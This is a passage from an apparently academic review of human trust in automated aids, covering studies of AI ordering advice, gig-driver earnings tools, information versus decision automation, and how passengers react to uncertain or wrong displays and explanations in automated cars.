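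People with the AI adopted its order in 48.3% of rounds when demand was highly uncertain and in 37.5% when it was fairly stable. But their trust in it, on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.47 to 3.82 under high uncertainty and rose from 4.41 to 4.82 under low uncertainty, so use was a misleading measure of trust in this comparison.

Participants used the AI more under high uncertainty, when they had more to gain from it. Always following it would have increased their earnings by 27%, compared with only 3% under low uncertainty, where their own orders were already nearly as good. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people facing erratic demand were more aware of their own limits.

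It is less clear why Dietvorst and Bharti found the opposite. The bread task rewarded profit over many rounds, and demand could be anywhere between 50 and 950, so few people probably had much hope of guessing it exactly. If people avoid algorithms because they hope for a near-perfect answer, that hope may have been too weak here to matter. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation.

In the last five rounds in which the AI was available, its orders were within about 3% of the best possible quantities, so bad decisions did not cause the loss of trust. A nearly ideal order of bread still leaves the shop with unsold loaves one day and empty shelves the next. Participants did not know the range of demand, so they could easily have mistaken bad luck for bad advice. But lower trust is somewhat reasonable, because orders match sales less often when sales are erratic.

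Altintas and colleagues found that, at both levels of uncertainty, participants trusted the AI more when they saw its running total profit next to their own. This makes sense because chance gains and losses partly even out over many rounds, so total profit reflects the AI's decisions better than one day's sales do.

### Gig drivers and their estimated earnings

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied people whose actual income depended on unpredictable demand, whereas the bread-shop managers on a crowdsourcing site had only a small bonus at stake. They gave 51 ride and delivery drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended working hours and used past earnings in the same city and time slot to estimate what the drivers would earn. The tool could not account for the day's actual demand, which the drivers didn't know in advance either.

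Drivers used the tool on seven days within a two-week period and could ignore its schedule. The researchers used the same estimation method for everyone but varied the display. One group saw average earnings for the week, and another saw averages for each day. A third saw ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of past earnings. The fourth saw the same ranges with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn. All four displays also gave hourly estimates.

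Chen and colleagues hypothesized that drivers would trust the tool more when their earnings met or exceeded its estimates, and would rely on it more in that case even at the same level of trust. They also expected daily estimates to raise both trust and reliance, and ranges to lower both because ranges show how far off an estimate can be.

| Display | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust during use (1–5) | Reliance during use (0–1) | Trust at the end (1–5) |
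|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly averages | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.59 |
| Daily averages | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 | 3.27 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 | 3.52 |
| Ranges with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 | 3.21 |

All of these figures except trust before use come from statistical models that adjust for how drivers' earnings turned out, so they are useful for comparing displays but are not plain averages.

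Contrary to the fourth hypothesis, ranges raised trust before the drivers had used the tool (p = 0.028 compared with weekly averages). The advantage was no longer statistically significant once they began using it, and it had disappeared by the end. Cautious wording seems to have cancelled the benefit of the ranges, since drivers who saw it trusted the tool less than those who saw ranges alone, both before and during use. None of these differences is very secure, because there were only about a dozen drivers per display and six pairs of displays to compare.

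Reliance was higher with daily averages and with cautiously worded ranges than with weekly averages, although neither display raised trust. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured reliance. They counted drivers as not relying on the tool if they wanted to use it less the next day, paused it, or didn't complete the next day's survey. A driver who forgot the survey would therefore be counted the same way as one who rejected the tool. The measure also doesn't record whether drivers worked the recommended hours.

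Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and more dropped out of the groups that saw weekly averages or plain ranges. Chen and colleagues note that dissatisfied drivers in those groups may have left instead of reporting low trust, which would make those displays look better than they were.

Drivers also reported more trust on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated. The difference was about half a point at the start of the study. On those days, their reliance was also 0.21 higher at the same level of trust. The effect on trust did not clearly last, since how drivers' earnings compared with the estimate on the first day did not reliably predict their trust at the end.

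Drivers reported that 49% of the time they earned about what the tool estimated, 23% of the time they earned more, and 28% of the time they earned less. A disappointing day was therefore weak evidence against the estimates, particularly since either slow demand or a bad forecast could explain it. The researchers did not ask drivers which explanation they believed and did not measure perceived risk.

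Interviews with seven of the drivers suggest why ranges did not have a lasting effect. Three of the four interviewees who had seen ranges liked them and paid particular attention to the optimistic end. One of the three lost trust in the tool largely because he thought the pessimistic end was too low. He and another driver found it hard to believe that anyone could earn so little, although one in ten of the past earnings used to make the estimate had been even lower.

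## Information support compared with decision support

The gig drivers' tool estimated their earnings and recommended a schedule. Drivers given only the estimate would have had to plan the week themselves, and a bad estimate would have spoiled their plans, while drivers given only the schedule could have followed or ignored it. Several experiments compare these two kinds of help, and some deliberately introduce errors into the help.

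### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage. A dose calculator, for example, acquires information when it fetches a child's weight from the record, and analyses it when it compares the weight with a growth chart. It selects a decision when it recommends a dose, and carries it out when it sets the pump that delivers the dose.

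Researchers often group the first two stages as information automation and the last two as decision automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an American missile-defence system that heavily automates the first three stages but leaves people in control of the launch.

Suppose the calculator only fetches the patient's weight, and fetches the wrong one. The nurse then works out the dose herself and gets a wrong answer, even though her arithmetic is correct, because the machine's failure gave her a bad input. If the calculator instead recommends a dose using a faulty rule, she receives a bad decision, which she can still reject if she has another way to work out the dose.

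An information aid gives a person information and a decision aid gives a recommendation, but the same fault could cause an error in either. An information aid may show the wrong weight for a patient because the scale was off or because the software read the wrong field. A decision aid may recommend the wrong dose because of that same false weight. Experiments that compare the two kinds of aid show how people cope with bad information compared with bad recommendations, but they don't separate input uncertainty from decision errors inside the machine.

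### Wrong advice on a simulated battlefield

In an early comparison by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants identified and engaged aircraft in an air-defence task. An imperfect aid gave them either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity. The aid's errors did more harm when it gave recommendations than when it gave status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran a more detailed version. Their participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units with facts such as the distance between them. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best. The aids were correct 80% or 60% of the time.

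When the advice was correct, every aid made participants more accurate, and the decision aids also made them faster. The decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and the one that showed a single best choice improved it most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The ranked list still contained every option, but it prevented errors no better than the aids that hid most of them.

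The harm from wrong advice was greater at 80% reliability than at 60%. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, in which people look out for errors less as errors become rarer. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) describe the same mechanism in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, an analysis of 18 experiments. Operators can become complacent when a highly reliable system works properly for a long time before its first failure.

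A more reliable aid can still be safer overall, even if people follow a larger share of its wrong recommendations, because it makes fewer of them. Suppose people follow half of the wrong recommendations from an aid that is right 80% of the time, but only 30% of those from an aid that is right 60% of the time. In 100 cases, the first aid leads them into 10 errors (half of 20) and the second into 12 (30% of 40).

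Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that an information aid doesn't put a value on the options or hide the raw data, so people keep evaluating the options themselves. This seems to explain why errors in the information aid did no harm in this task, where the map stayed on the screen next to the list and participants could compare the two. Evaluating the options herself would not help a nurse who sees a false weight and has no scale, because even a careful evaluation would start from that weight.

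### Ice on the wing or on the tail

A study of aircraft icing is closer to the nurse's situation, because pilots can't see all of the ice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar et al., 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they relied mainly on looking for ice. But the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, is not always visible from the cockpit. The location of the ice matters because a pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a stalled wing, but has to raise it if the tailplane has stalled.

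Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of aid in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was (information automation), and the third had a command display that recommended a response (decision automation). Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

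Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots in both groups handled the icing worse than pilots with no display. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Wrong information harmed performance here, which it did not do on the simulated battlefield. The most likely reason is that the pilots had less to check it against. The simulator let them feel the aircraft shake, but they had no equivalent of the map. A pilot who knows how a type of icing feels has some independent evidence, which may be why wrong information did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar. This explanation is tentative because the tasks also differ in other ways and each group had only nine pilots.

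Participants in neither experiment were told why the advice was wrong. A real icing system could fail because its measurements are inaccurate or because it misinterprets accurate ones. The system that Bragg and colleagues were developing estimates the severity of icing from noisy measurements of how the aircraft flies, including its speed and the angle of its wings to the oncoming air. Long waves of rising and sinking air can also slow an aircraft in a way that resembles icing, so a system could misread even accurate measurements.

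### How reliable a decision aid has to be

The two experiments suggest a simple way to compare aids. Let R be the aid's reliability, a the person's accuracy when the aid is right, and b the person's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

overall accuracy = R × a + (1 − R) × b

Decision aids tend to have a higher a and a lower b than information aids. Suppose a nurse without an aid gets 90% of doses right. With an information aid, she gets 94% right when it is correct and 85% when it is wrong. With a decision aid, the figures are 98% and 50%. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the icing study.)

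| Reliability of the aid | No aid | Information aid | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 88.4% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 90.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% |

The decision aid overtakes the information aid at a reliability of just under 90%, and below about 83% it is worse than no aid. The table holds b constant as the aid improves, but Rovira and colleagues' results suggest that b falls. If the nurse checked so little at 90% reliability that she got only 20% of doses right when the decision aid was wrong, her overall accuracy would be 90.2%, hardly better than with no aid.

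Parasuraman and colleagues' model leads to similar advice. It allows very high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, particularly when the algorithms are highly reliable, but only a moderate level for risky decisions, with a person making the final choice. Reliability matters even when automation only provides information. In the icing study, the status display was wrong 30% of the time, and its errors made pilots perform worse than they would have without it.

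Bragg and colleagues favour a command display when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, and a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time to think. These conditions can conflict, since a stall near the ground requires an immediate response and a wrong action there would be very serious. A designer would then need estimates of how often each display is wrong and how much time a pilot loses working out the response.

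Knowing a system's overall reliability also does little to help a pilot judge a particular warning. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argue that operators who know only this figure find it hard to decide case by case whether to follow the system's advice. To address this, they studied a continuously updated display of the system's confidence. In a decision aid, though, such a display, like a confidence figure beside a dose, doesn't show the user what to check.

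The evidence for information aids also comes mostly from simplified tasks. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens in practice. An operator in a real plant may have colleagues to ask, procedures to follow and other displays to check, any of which could change how much damage a wrong recommendation does.

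### Half a metre or seventy metres up

Nobody could be hurt in these simulations, so Hoesterey and Onnasch (2022) used virtual reality to make mistakes feel dangerous, whereas other studies used cover stories and time penalties. Their 65 participants played technicians on another planet who had to walk across a ramp to restart a machine. Some atmospheric conditions would damage the ramp unless the technician first coated it with the right alloy. After a wrong choice, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who didn't retreat quickly fell for 1.5 seconds before the scene faded to white. The ramp was either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and every participant worked at both heights.

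The information aid, which 31 people used, reported whether something was wrong with the atmosphere and whether the cause was "chemical" or "energetic". This narrowed the possible problems from six to three. The decision aid, which the other 34 used, named the exact problem and the liquids to mix for the alloy. With either aid, a participant needed two instrument readings to be sure of the problem. Both aids were always correct, but the researchers told everyone that the aid was very reliable and that they should always verify it.

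The table gives the main effect sizes. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of variation that an effect explains, after excluding variation explained by the other effects in the analysis. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

| Result | Effect size |
|---|---|
| More perceived risk at 70 metres, single question | ηp² = 0.51 |
| More perceived risk at 70 metres, questionnaire | ηp² = 0.28 |
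| Higher early trust in the information aid | ηp² = 0.13 |
| Effect of height on trust | none detected (F < 1) |
| More readings checked at 70 metres | ηp² = 0.10 |
| Difference between the aids in the effect of height on checking | ηp² = 0.06 |
| Fewer readings checked with the decision aid, at half a metre | d = 0.94 |
| Fewer readings checked with the decision aid, at 70 metres | d = 0.69 |

Height clearly made people feel at risk, though less so as they got used to it. Height did not change how much they trusted the aid, which is sensible, because being 70 metres up is not evidence about whether a diagnosis is correct. Trust did fall under high risk in the driving study by Ebinger and colleagues, but in that study the car itself swerved and the rain gave drivers a reason to doubt its sensors.

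Height changed people's behaviour only in the decision-aid group. They checked less at half a metre than at 70 metres, and their checking also declined more over the experiment at the lower height. Even at 70 metres they checked less than the information-aid group, so danger reduced their overreliance but did not eliminate it.

Participants with the information aid had to take readings to find out which of three problems they faced, so their checking could not fall much. The number of readings they took is therefore weak evidence of their trust, and it does not show that information aids keep people careful whatever the stakes. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked anything. Those people had almost certainly used the decision aid, since the task was hard to do without readings otherwise, so the full difference between the groups was probably somewhat larger.

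Participants trusted the decision aid less than the information aid at first, but they also checked it less. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest that participants saw the information aid as a helpful tool and the decision aid as something they had to supervise. Participants may instead have trusted the information aid more because its diagnoses were less specific. "Chemical" covers three problems, so it is more likely to be right than a diagnosis that names one of them. By the end, after seeing their aid make no mistakes, the two groups gave similarly high ratings on a single trust question.

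Nobody in this experiment received false information or a wrong recommendation, so it didn't test the effect of either kind of failure. The results concern only how people treat the two kinds of aid while both work. Hoesterey and Onnasch propose adding failures in later experiments.

Their task would be suitable for testing both sources of error. If the instruments were accurate and the decision aid named the wrong problem, checking two readings would reveal the mistake. If an instrument were faulty, the aid and the participant would rely on the same false reading, and checking it would only make the participant more confident. The pharmacist who recalculates a dose from the wrong weight has the same problem.

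### Whether distrust spreads

A system often provides both information and decisions. A nurse who catches a calculator using a patient's old weight, for example, might also start to doubt its arithmetic.

Muir and Moray (1996) studied operators of a simulated pasteurising plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to the automation. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same system.

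If this applies to dose calculators, the nurse's reaction depends on what she regards as one component. If a calculator fetches the weight and computes the dose in a single window, a wrong weight alone may make her distrust both functions. If a separate device supplies the weight, she may distrust only that device.

Such spreading can waste time. Calculator B, from the earlier comparison, often receives bad weights but miscalculates only 1.25% of doses from good ones. Its overall error rate is 11%. If a run of bad weights led the nurse to believe that it also miscalculated 10% of doses from good weights, she would expect it to be wrong in 18% of cases. She would then spend time redoing sums that are nearly always right instead of weighing children.

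The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it used to be. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's work, by Lee and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. In the replication, which used undergraduates and a simulated pasteuriser with various errors, dependability predicted overall trust best throughout, whereas Muir and Moray had given a larger role to faith in the machine. Participants also used automatic control more than the original operators had. These discrepancies concern what trust is based on and how much people used the automation, so they don't directly contradict the finding that distrust spreads within a component, but they are a reason not to rely on it heavily.

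Research on airline passengers found that distrust can spread further. When one automated component of an aircraft failed, people also distrusted components that were independent of it. Passengers may have less reason than plant operators to learn which components depend on each other. A nurse is probably between the two, because she uses the calculator every day but may not know where it gets its weights.

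Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, say it is unresolved whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses trust only in that function or treats all of the car's automated functions as one system. They call the first possibility component-specific trust, which is close to what Lee and See call functional specificity.

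## Perception errors and planning errors in automated driving

Most functions in a fully automated car use each other's results, so a failure in one can be a reason to trust the others less. If cruise control and lane keeping had nothing in common, by contrast, a driver could sensibly keep trusting the lane keeping after the cruise control failed. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, describe a common scheme with three main stages. The car uses data from cameras, radar, laser scanners, maps and satellite positioning to detect objects around it. It then predicts where each object will go and plans a manoeuvre that allows for their movements. It can predict the movements only of objects it has detected, and planning needs the results of both earlier stages.

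When an automated car brakes hard for no good reason, the passenger feels the same jolt whatever the cause. The car may have classified a statue as a pedestrian about to cross. It may have detected a real pedestrian but wrongly predicted that she would step into the road. Or it may have correctly predicted that she would stay on the pavement and braked anyway.

### Where the system begins

When the car brakes for a statue, its planner responds properly to the information it receives. How to classify the error depends on which stages are counted as part of "the system", as with the mislabelled image passed to a robot's steering program.

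In a hypothetical example, a car chooses the wrong manoeuvre in 65 of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A dirty camera supplies a useless image in 5 of these cases, detection fails on a clear image in 20, prediction fails after correct detection in 30, and planning fails after correct prediction in 10.

| Stages that count as the system | Decision errors | Errors from bad input |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 10 | 55 |
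| Prediction and planning | 40 | 25 |
| Detection, prediction and planning | 60 | 5 |

An engineer who works on the planner could blame bad input for 55 of the 65 errors, while someone who bought the car could blame it for only 5. The passenger's risk is the same either way. In studies of passengers, it usually makes sense to treat the whole car as the system, because passengers can't correct a detection the way a nurse can reweigh a child. Input uncertainty then covers problems such as dirty cameras and out-of-date maps. An out-of-date map is one possible cause of the trouble in the construction zone that Avetisyan and colleagues showed their participants.

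Predictions can also be uncertain when no stage has failed. A pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb may not have decided whether to cross, and the planner can allow for this by slowing down. A wrong input often does no harm, as when a car classifies a van as a bus but, as it normally will, still stops behind it. In the formula from the dose calculators, r, the error rate on bad input, is close to zero for such mix-ups and much higher for undetected pedestrians.

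Detection and prediction correspond roughly to information automation, and planning to decision automation. Passengers experience the ride and see whatever the car displays, rather than receiving the output of these stages as advice, so most researchers have studied the stages by changing the display.

### Displaying each stage

Colley and colleagues filmed a ride through a busy inner city from the passenger seat and added graphics that appeared to be on the windscreen. The detection display coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow. The prediction display put a circle above each pedestrian, coloured light blue if the person was likely to stay on the pavement, dark blue if likely to cross, and yellow if the intention was unclear. It also drew arrows ahead of other vehicles, ranging from blue for a certain prediction to pink for an uncertain one. The planning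 display drew similar arrows ahead of the car itself.

Each of the 216 online participants watched one of eight versions of the same filmed ride. The versions covered every combination of the three displays, including no display, and only the displays differed. Neural networks produced the coloured objects and the pedestrian circles, and some of their results were wrong, but these errors could not affect the car's driving because the ride had already been filmed. The researchers drew the vehicle arrows by hand.

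The prediction display did worst. The table compares the four groups that saw it with the four that didn't. Workload is rated from 1 to 20 and the other measures from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Without prediction display | With prediction display |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Visual clutter | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| The car recognises all pedestrians | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognises all vehicles | 5.73 | 5.02 |
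| The car steers perfectly | 5.99 | 5.64 |
| I would have performed better than the car | 3.75 | 4.28 |

People who saw the prediction display disliked it and also thought less of the car. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which an impression of one attribute influences judgments of others. The lower steering rating fits this idea, since a wrong guess about a pedestrian's intentions is not good evidence of poor steering. But the difference was small (p = 0.03), and the researchers tested more than two dozen ratings, so it could easily be due to chance.

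The ratings of signpost recognition are a better hint. They were lower with both the prediction and planning displays, although neither marks signposts. A halo effect would explain this, but passengers who see graphics on people and cars and none on signs may instead conclude that the car has not noticed the signs. When the researchers designed the displays, they worried that people might take an unmarked object for an undetected one.

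The display itself could explain the lower rating for recognising pedestrians, without a halo effect. A circle can appear only above a person the network has found, so a pedestrian without a circle looks like one the car has missed. The circles and the red colouring also came from different networks, which could miss different people. The researchers did not report whether the participants who disliked the display most also rated the car lowest, a comparison that would have tested for a halo effect.

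They interpret the higher ratings from people who saw less as a sign of overtrust. That may be right, since those participants had seen few or none of the networks' mistakes. But the study didn't measure how well a real car with these networks would drive, so it can't show which ratings were more accurate.

Average trust on a five-point scale was lower among people who saw a display of the car's planned path (3.11) than among those who didn't (3.54). A follow-up a year later found the opposite.

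### Uncertain paths

*Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments. In the first, 280 people watched a simulated city ride. Twelve groups saw paths drawn ahead of the car and other vehicles as lines, double lines or widening cones. Some paths changed from blue to red, or faded out, to show that the car was less certain about the more distant future. A thirteenth group saw no paths.

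The researchers had scripted every vehicle's movements, so even the predictions marked as uncertain were correct, which is necessary for testing input uncertainty separately from error. None of the graphics reliably changed trust, perceived safety or workload. Each group had only about 21 people, but the comparison of coloured with uncoloured paths had about 130 on each side, enough to detect a moderate loss of trust. Perhaps people don't mind this kind of uncertainty because they know nobody can be sure what another driver will do in a few seconds.

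In the first experiment, no method of conveying uncertainty was clearly best, although the paper's abstract states that colour was. The researchers chose a coloured line for the second experiment partly because of earlier research.

The second experiment used real footage from a research vehicle with cameras, radar and laser scanners. For each nearby vehicle, a neural network forecast six possible paths over the next three seconds, and the display showed only the most probable one. The network had won a prediction competition in 2019, but its predicted end points on the competition's data were off by about 4 metres on average, roughly the length of a car. A planner has to work with inputs this inaccurate even when the system is working normally.

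The 238 participants saw the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Again, only the display changed. A person had driven the research vehicle, and the researchers calculated the planned path afterwards, so participants were rating human driving that was presented as automated.

Trust averaged 3.71 with the planned path shown and 3.41 without it. Showing the predicted paths of other vehicles raised ratings of the car's steering from 5.51 to 5.93 and of its braking and acceleration from 5.24 to 5.67. These paths did not change ratings of how well the car recognised other vehicles or predicted their paths, even though they displayed this information. According to the abstract, they also improved perceived safety, but the difference is not significant in the results section.

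Prediction displays therefore worsened opinions of the steering in 2022 and improved them in 2023, although each experiment used the same ride for everyone. The 2023 footage came from a calmer town, and its display had no circles above pedestrians. Without the circles, participants had fewer visible mistakes to notice, which may explain the better ratings. The missing circles can't explain why the planned path lowered trust in 2022 and raised it in 2023. That path was hand-drawn in 2022 and a real planning program calculated it in 2023, but participants may not have been able to tell the difference.

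One participant in 2023 was worried about the car's decisions, and said that the colours on the planned path raised doubts about whether the car could do the driving. Another was worried about the car's input, and asked what would happen if ice covered the cameras.

### Six commutes with imperfect displays

These experiments each lasted a few minutes, and passengers might react differently to imperfect displays once they are used to them. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch videos of six real city rides of eight minutes each, one every morning and evening for three days. The videos showed coloured objects and icons for pedestrians' intentions, including the networks' real mistakes, but the rides were smooth.

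Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.94 to 1.60 over the same three days. Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to displays of uncertainty can build trust.

The evidence that trust rose is convincing, but it doesn't show that the displays caused the rise, because every participant saw them on every ride. Six uneventful journeys might have raised trust without the displays. Everyone also watched the videos in the same order, so trust may have risen because the last day's traffic was easier. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study in which trust stayed level over five days. That study did not examine displays of uncertainty, but it differed in too many other ways to serve as a control group.

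The researchers also suggest that participants developed more realistic expectations, but this is hard to judge from rising trust alone. The networks were the same on all three days, so the increase was an improvement if participants were too suspicious at first, but it left them too trusting if their initial trust was about right.

Participants' comments were less positive than the averages. Of the 25 people who commented, 10 complained about incorrect graphics. One had seen the system mark a statue as a person. Another wrote of a flickering icon, "I'm never sure if he is crossing or not". A flickering icon could mean that the pedestrian is hard to read, which would be a reason for any driver to slow down, or that the network is unstable, which would be a reason to doubt the car.

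### Hearing what the car got wrong

Displays like these can reveal mistakes that don't affect the ride. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Oxford. Their 39 participants took three automated drives of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator and heard spoken explanations of what the car was doing.

On one drive, the explanations were vague. Pedestrians were "road users", everything else that moved was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign", with no mention of its colour. The other two drives had specific explanations, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". One of these drives had 1 wrong explanation out of 22, and the other had 12 out of 24. A wrong explanation might use "van" for a car or "cyclist" for a pedestrian.

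None of these mistakes affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions throughout. The researchers varied how much detail participants heard and how often the specific explanations were wrong. Participants rated each drive on seven-point scales and could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
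|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were about equally comfortable with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly always right. Specific explanations with frequent mistakes made them more anxious than either. The researchers did not vary the error rate behind the vague explanations, but passengers could not have heard the difference, because "road user" is correct for both a pedestrian and a cyclist. One participant said the car seemed to understand its surroundings better when it used general terms, because they were correct.

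Perceived safety was reliably lower with many errors than with one, but not reliably lower than with vague explanations, although the two gaps were almost the same size. With 39 participants, it would be unwise to treat these as different results. The same caution applies to the urge to take over, which was reliably stronger with many errors than with vague explanations, but not reliably stronger than with one error. Omeiza and colleagues infer that passengers may tolerate errors they know about, but the study may have been too small to detect the increase between one error and many. Each type of explanation also had its own route through the town, so differences between the routes could have contributed to the results.

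Whether the extra anxiety was reasonable depends on what the passengers were worried about. On these drives, the wrong labels caused no wrong manoeuvres, so r was zero and the labels added no risk, but a passenger has no way of knowing this. If a car labels pedestrians as cyclists half the time, it may one day predict that a pedestrian will move at a cyclist's speed. Omeiza and colleagues similarly argue that accurate labels matter in more complex traffic because road users differ in how they can manoeuvre.

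Some of the mistakes were more worrying than others. Calling a car a van is trivial, but one explanation was that the automated car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green. Moving was correct in this case, but a switched-off light does not always make it safe to go.

Vague explanations hide such faults and, like the played-down readings in the wine experiment, can lower the perceived risk without lowering the real risk. This is harmless if the faults never matter, but it deprives passengers of a warning when they do. A remote operator who can take control, or an engineer who has to fix the detection stage, needs a specific explanation.

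### The wrong reason and the wrong action

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, separated mistakes about the road from mistakes about the car's own action. Their 232 participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, with spoken and written explanations. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason. A third also got the action wrong, describing the car as "merging right" because of a cyclist.

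The car drove identically and lawfully in all three versions. Each participant saw nine scenes in every version, and the analysis covered 24 different scenes.

| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
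| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All of these differences were highly reliable. The last row surprised the researchers, because the driving was the same. The reaction is reasonable, though, because a 20-second clip contains little evidence about how well a car drives, and an explanation adds some. A car that brakes at the right moment for the wrong reason may mistime its braking on another occasion.

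The study's design may have made the drop larger. Participants watched the same scene three times with only the explanation changing, which would draw attention to the explanation. Afterwards, they said that the accuracy of the explanations had mattered more to their choices than the car's driving ability, and Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the experiment encouraged this. Participants' general trust in automated vehicles did not fall over the session, so they seem to have held the errors against the car in each clip and not against automated vehicles in general.

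A wrong reason looks like a perception error, and a wrong action looks more like a fault in planning or control. The experiment can't show fairly which does more damage, because the wrong action never appeared without the wrong reason. The table shows that confidence fell by 1.48 points when the reason was wrong and by another 0.84 when the action was wrong too, but the first drop left less room for the second. A fair comparison would have needed a fourth version in which only the action was wrong, "Merging right, a pedestrian is crossing the road".

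Some of the explanations with a wrong action named one that would have caused an accident if the car had taken it. These lowered confidence in the driving by 0.45 points more than those naming a harmless action. As with the severe and minor mistakes in image labelling, people responded to what an error could have led to as well as to how often errors occurred.

When a car's explanation mentions a cyclist but the person is a pedestrian, Kaufman and colleagues call this an explanation error, while Omeiza and colleagues call it a perception error. Either could be right in a real car. The car may have misclassified the pedestrian, or it may have classified her correctly and then used the wrong word, and a passenger would hear the same explanation either way. In the second case, the program that produces the explanations is at fault, and the planner had correct input.

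None of these experiments included a bad manoeuvre caused by a fault at a known stage. A study could film one unnecessary stop beside a statue and a waiting pedestrian, then show the same footage with three different displays. The first would mark the statue as a person about to cross. The second would predict that the real pedestrian was about to cross, and the third would correctly predict that she would stay put. The ride and the stakes would be identical, so any difference in perceived risk would come from the stage at which the car appeared to fail.

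## How users trace an error to its source

When a car brakes for no good reason, its passenger can rarely find out which stage failed. A nurse who discovers a wrong dose can weigh the child again and redo the sum, and she can estimate what she will find before doing either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the input was bad, given that the dose was wrong, is

P(bad input | wrong) = qr / [(1 − q)e + qr]

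Calculator A has a poor rule but usually receives accurate weights, so only 12 (11%) of its 110 wrong doses per thousand cases come from bad input. Calculator B has a good rule but often receives bad weights, so 100 (91%) of its 110 wrong doses per thousand cases come from bad input. A nurse checking a dose should therefore start by redoing the calculation if the ward uses A, or by weighing the child if it uses B.

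### Trust in the next dose

If the nurse already knows these rates, one more wrong dose should not change her trust, because she expected 11 in every 100. She usually won't know them. Suppose she knows only that the ward has one of the two calculators, and thinks either equally likely. A wrong dose alone doesn't help her tell which one the ward has, since both are wrong equally often, but the cause of the wrong dose is strong evidence.

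| What the nurse finds | Chance that the ward has B | Chance of a wrong dose for the next child, weight verified | Chance of a wrong dose for the next child, weight unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.6% | 11% |
| The weight was wrong | 89% | 2.2% | 11% |
| The weight was right | 9% | 9.2% | 11% |

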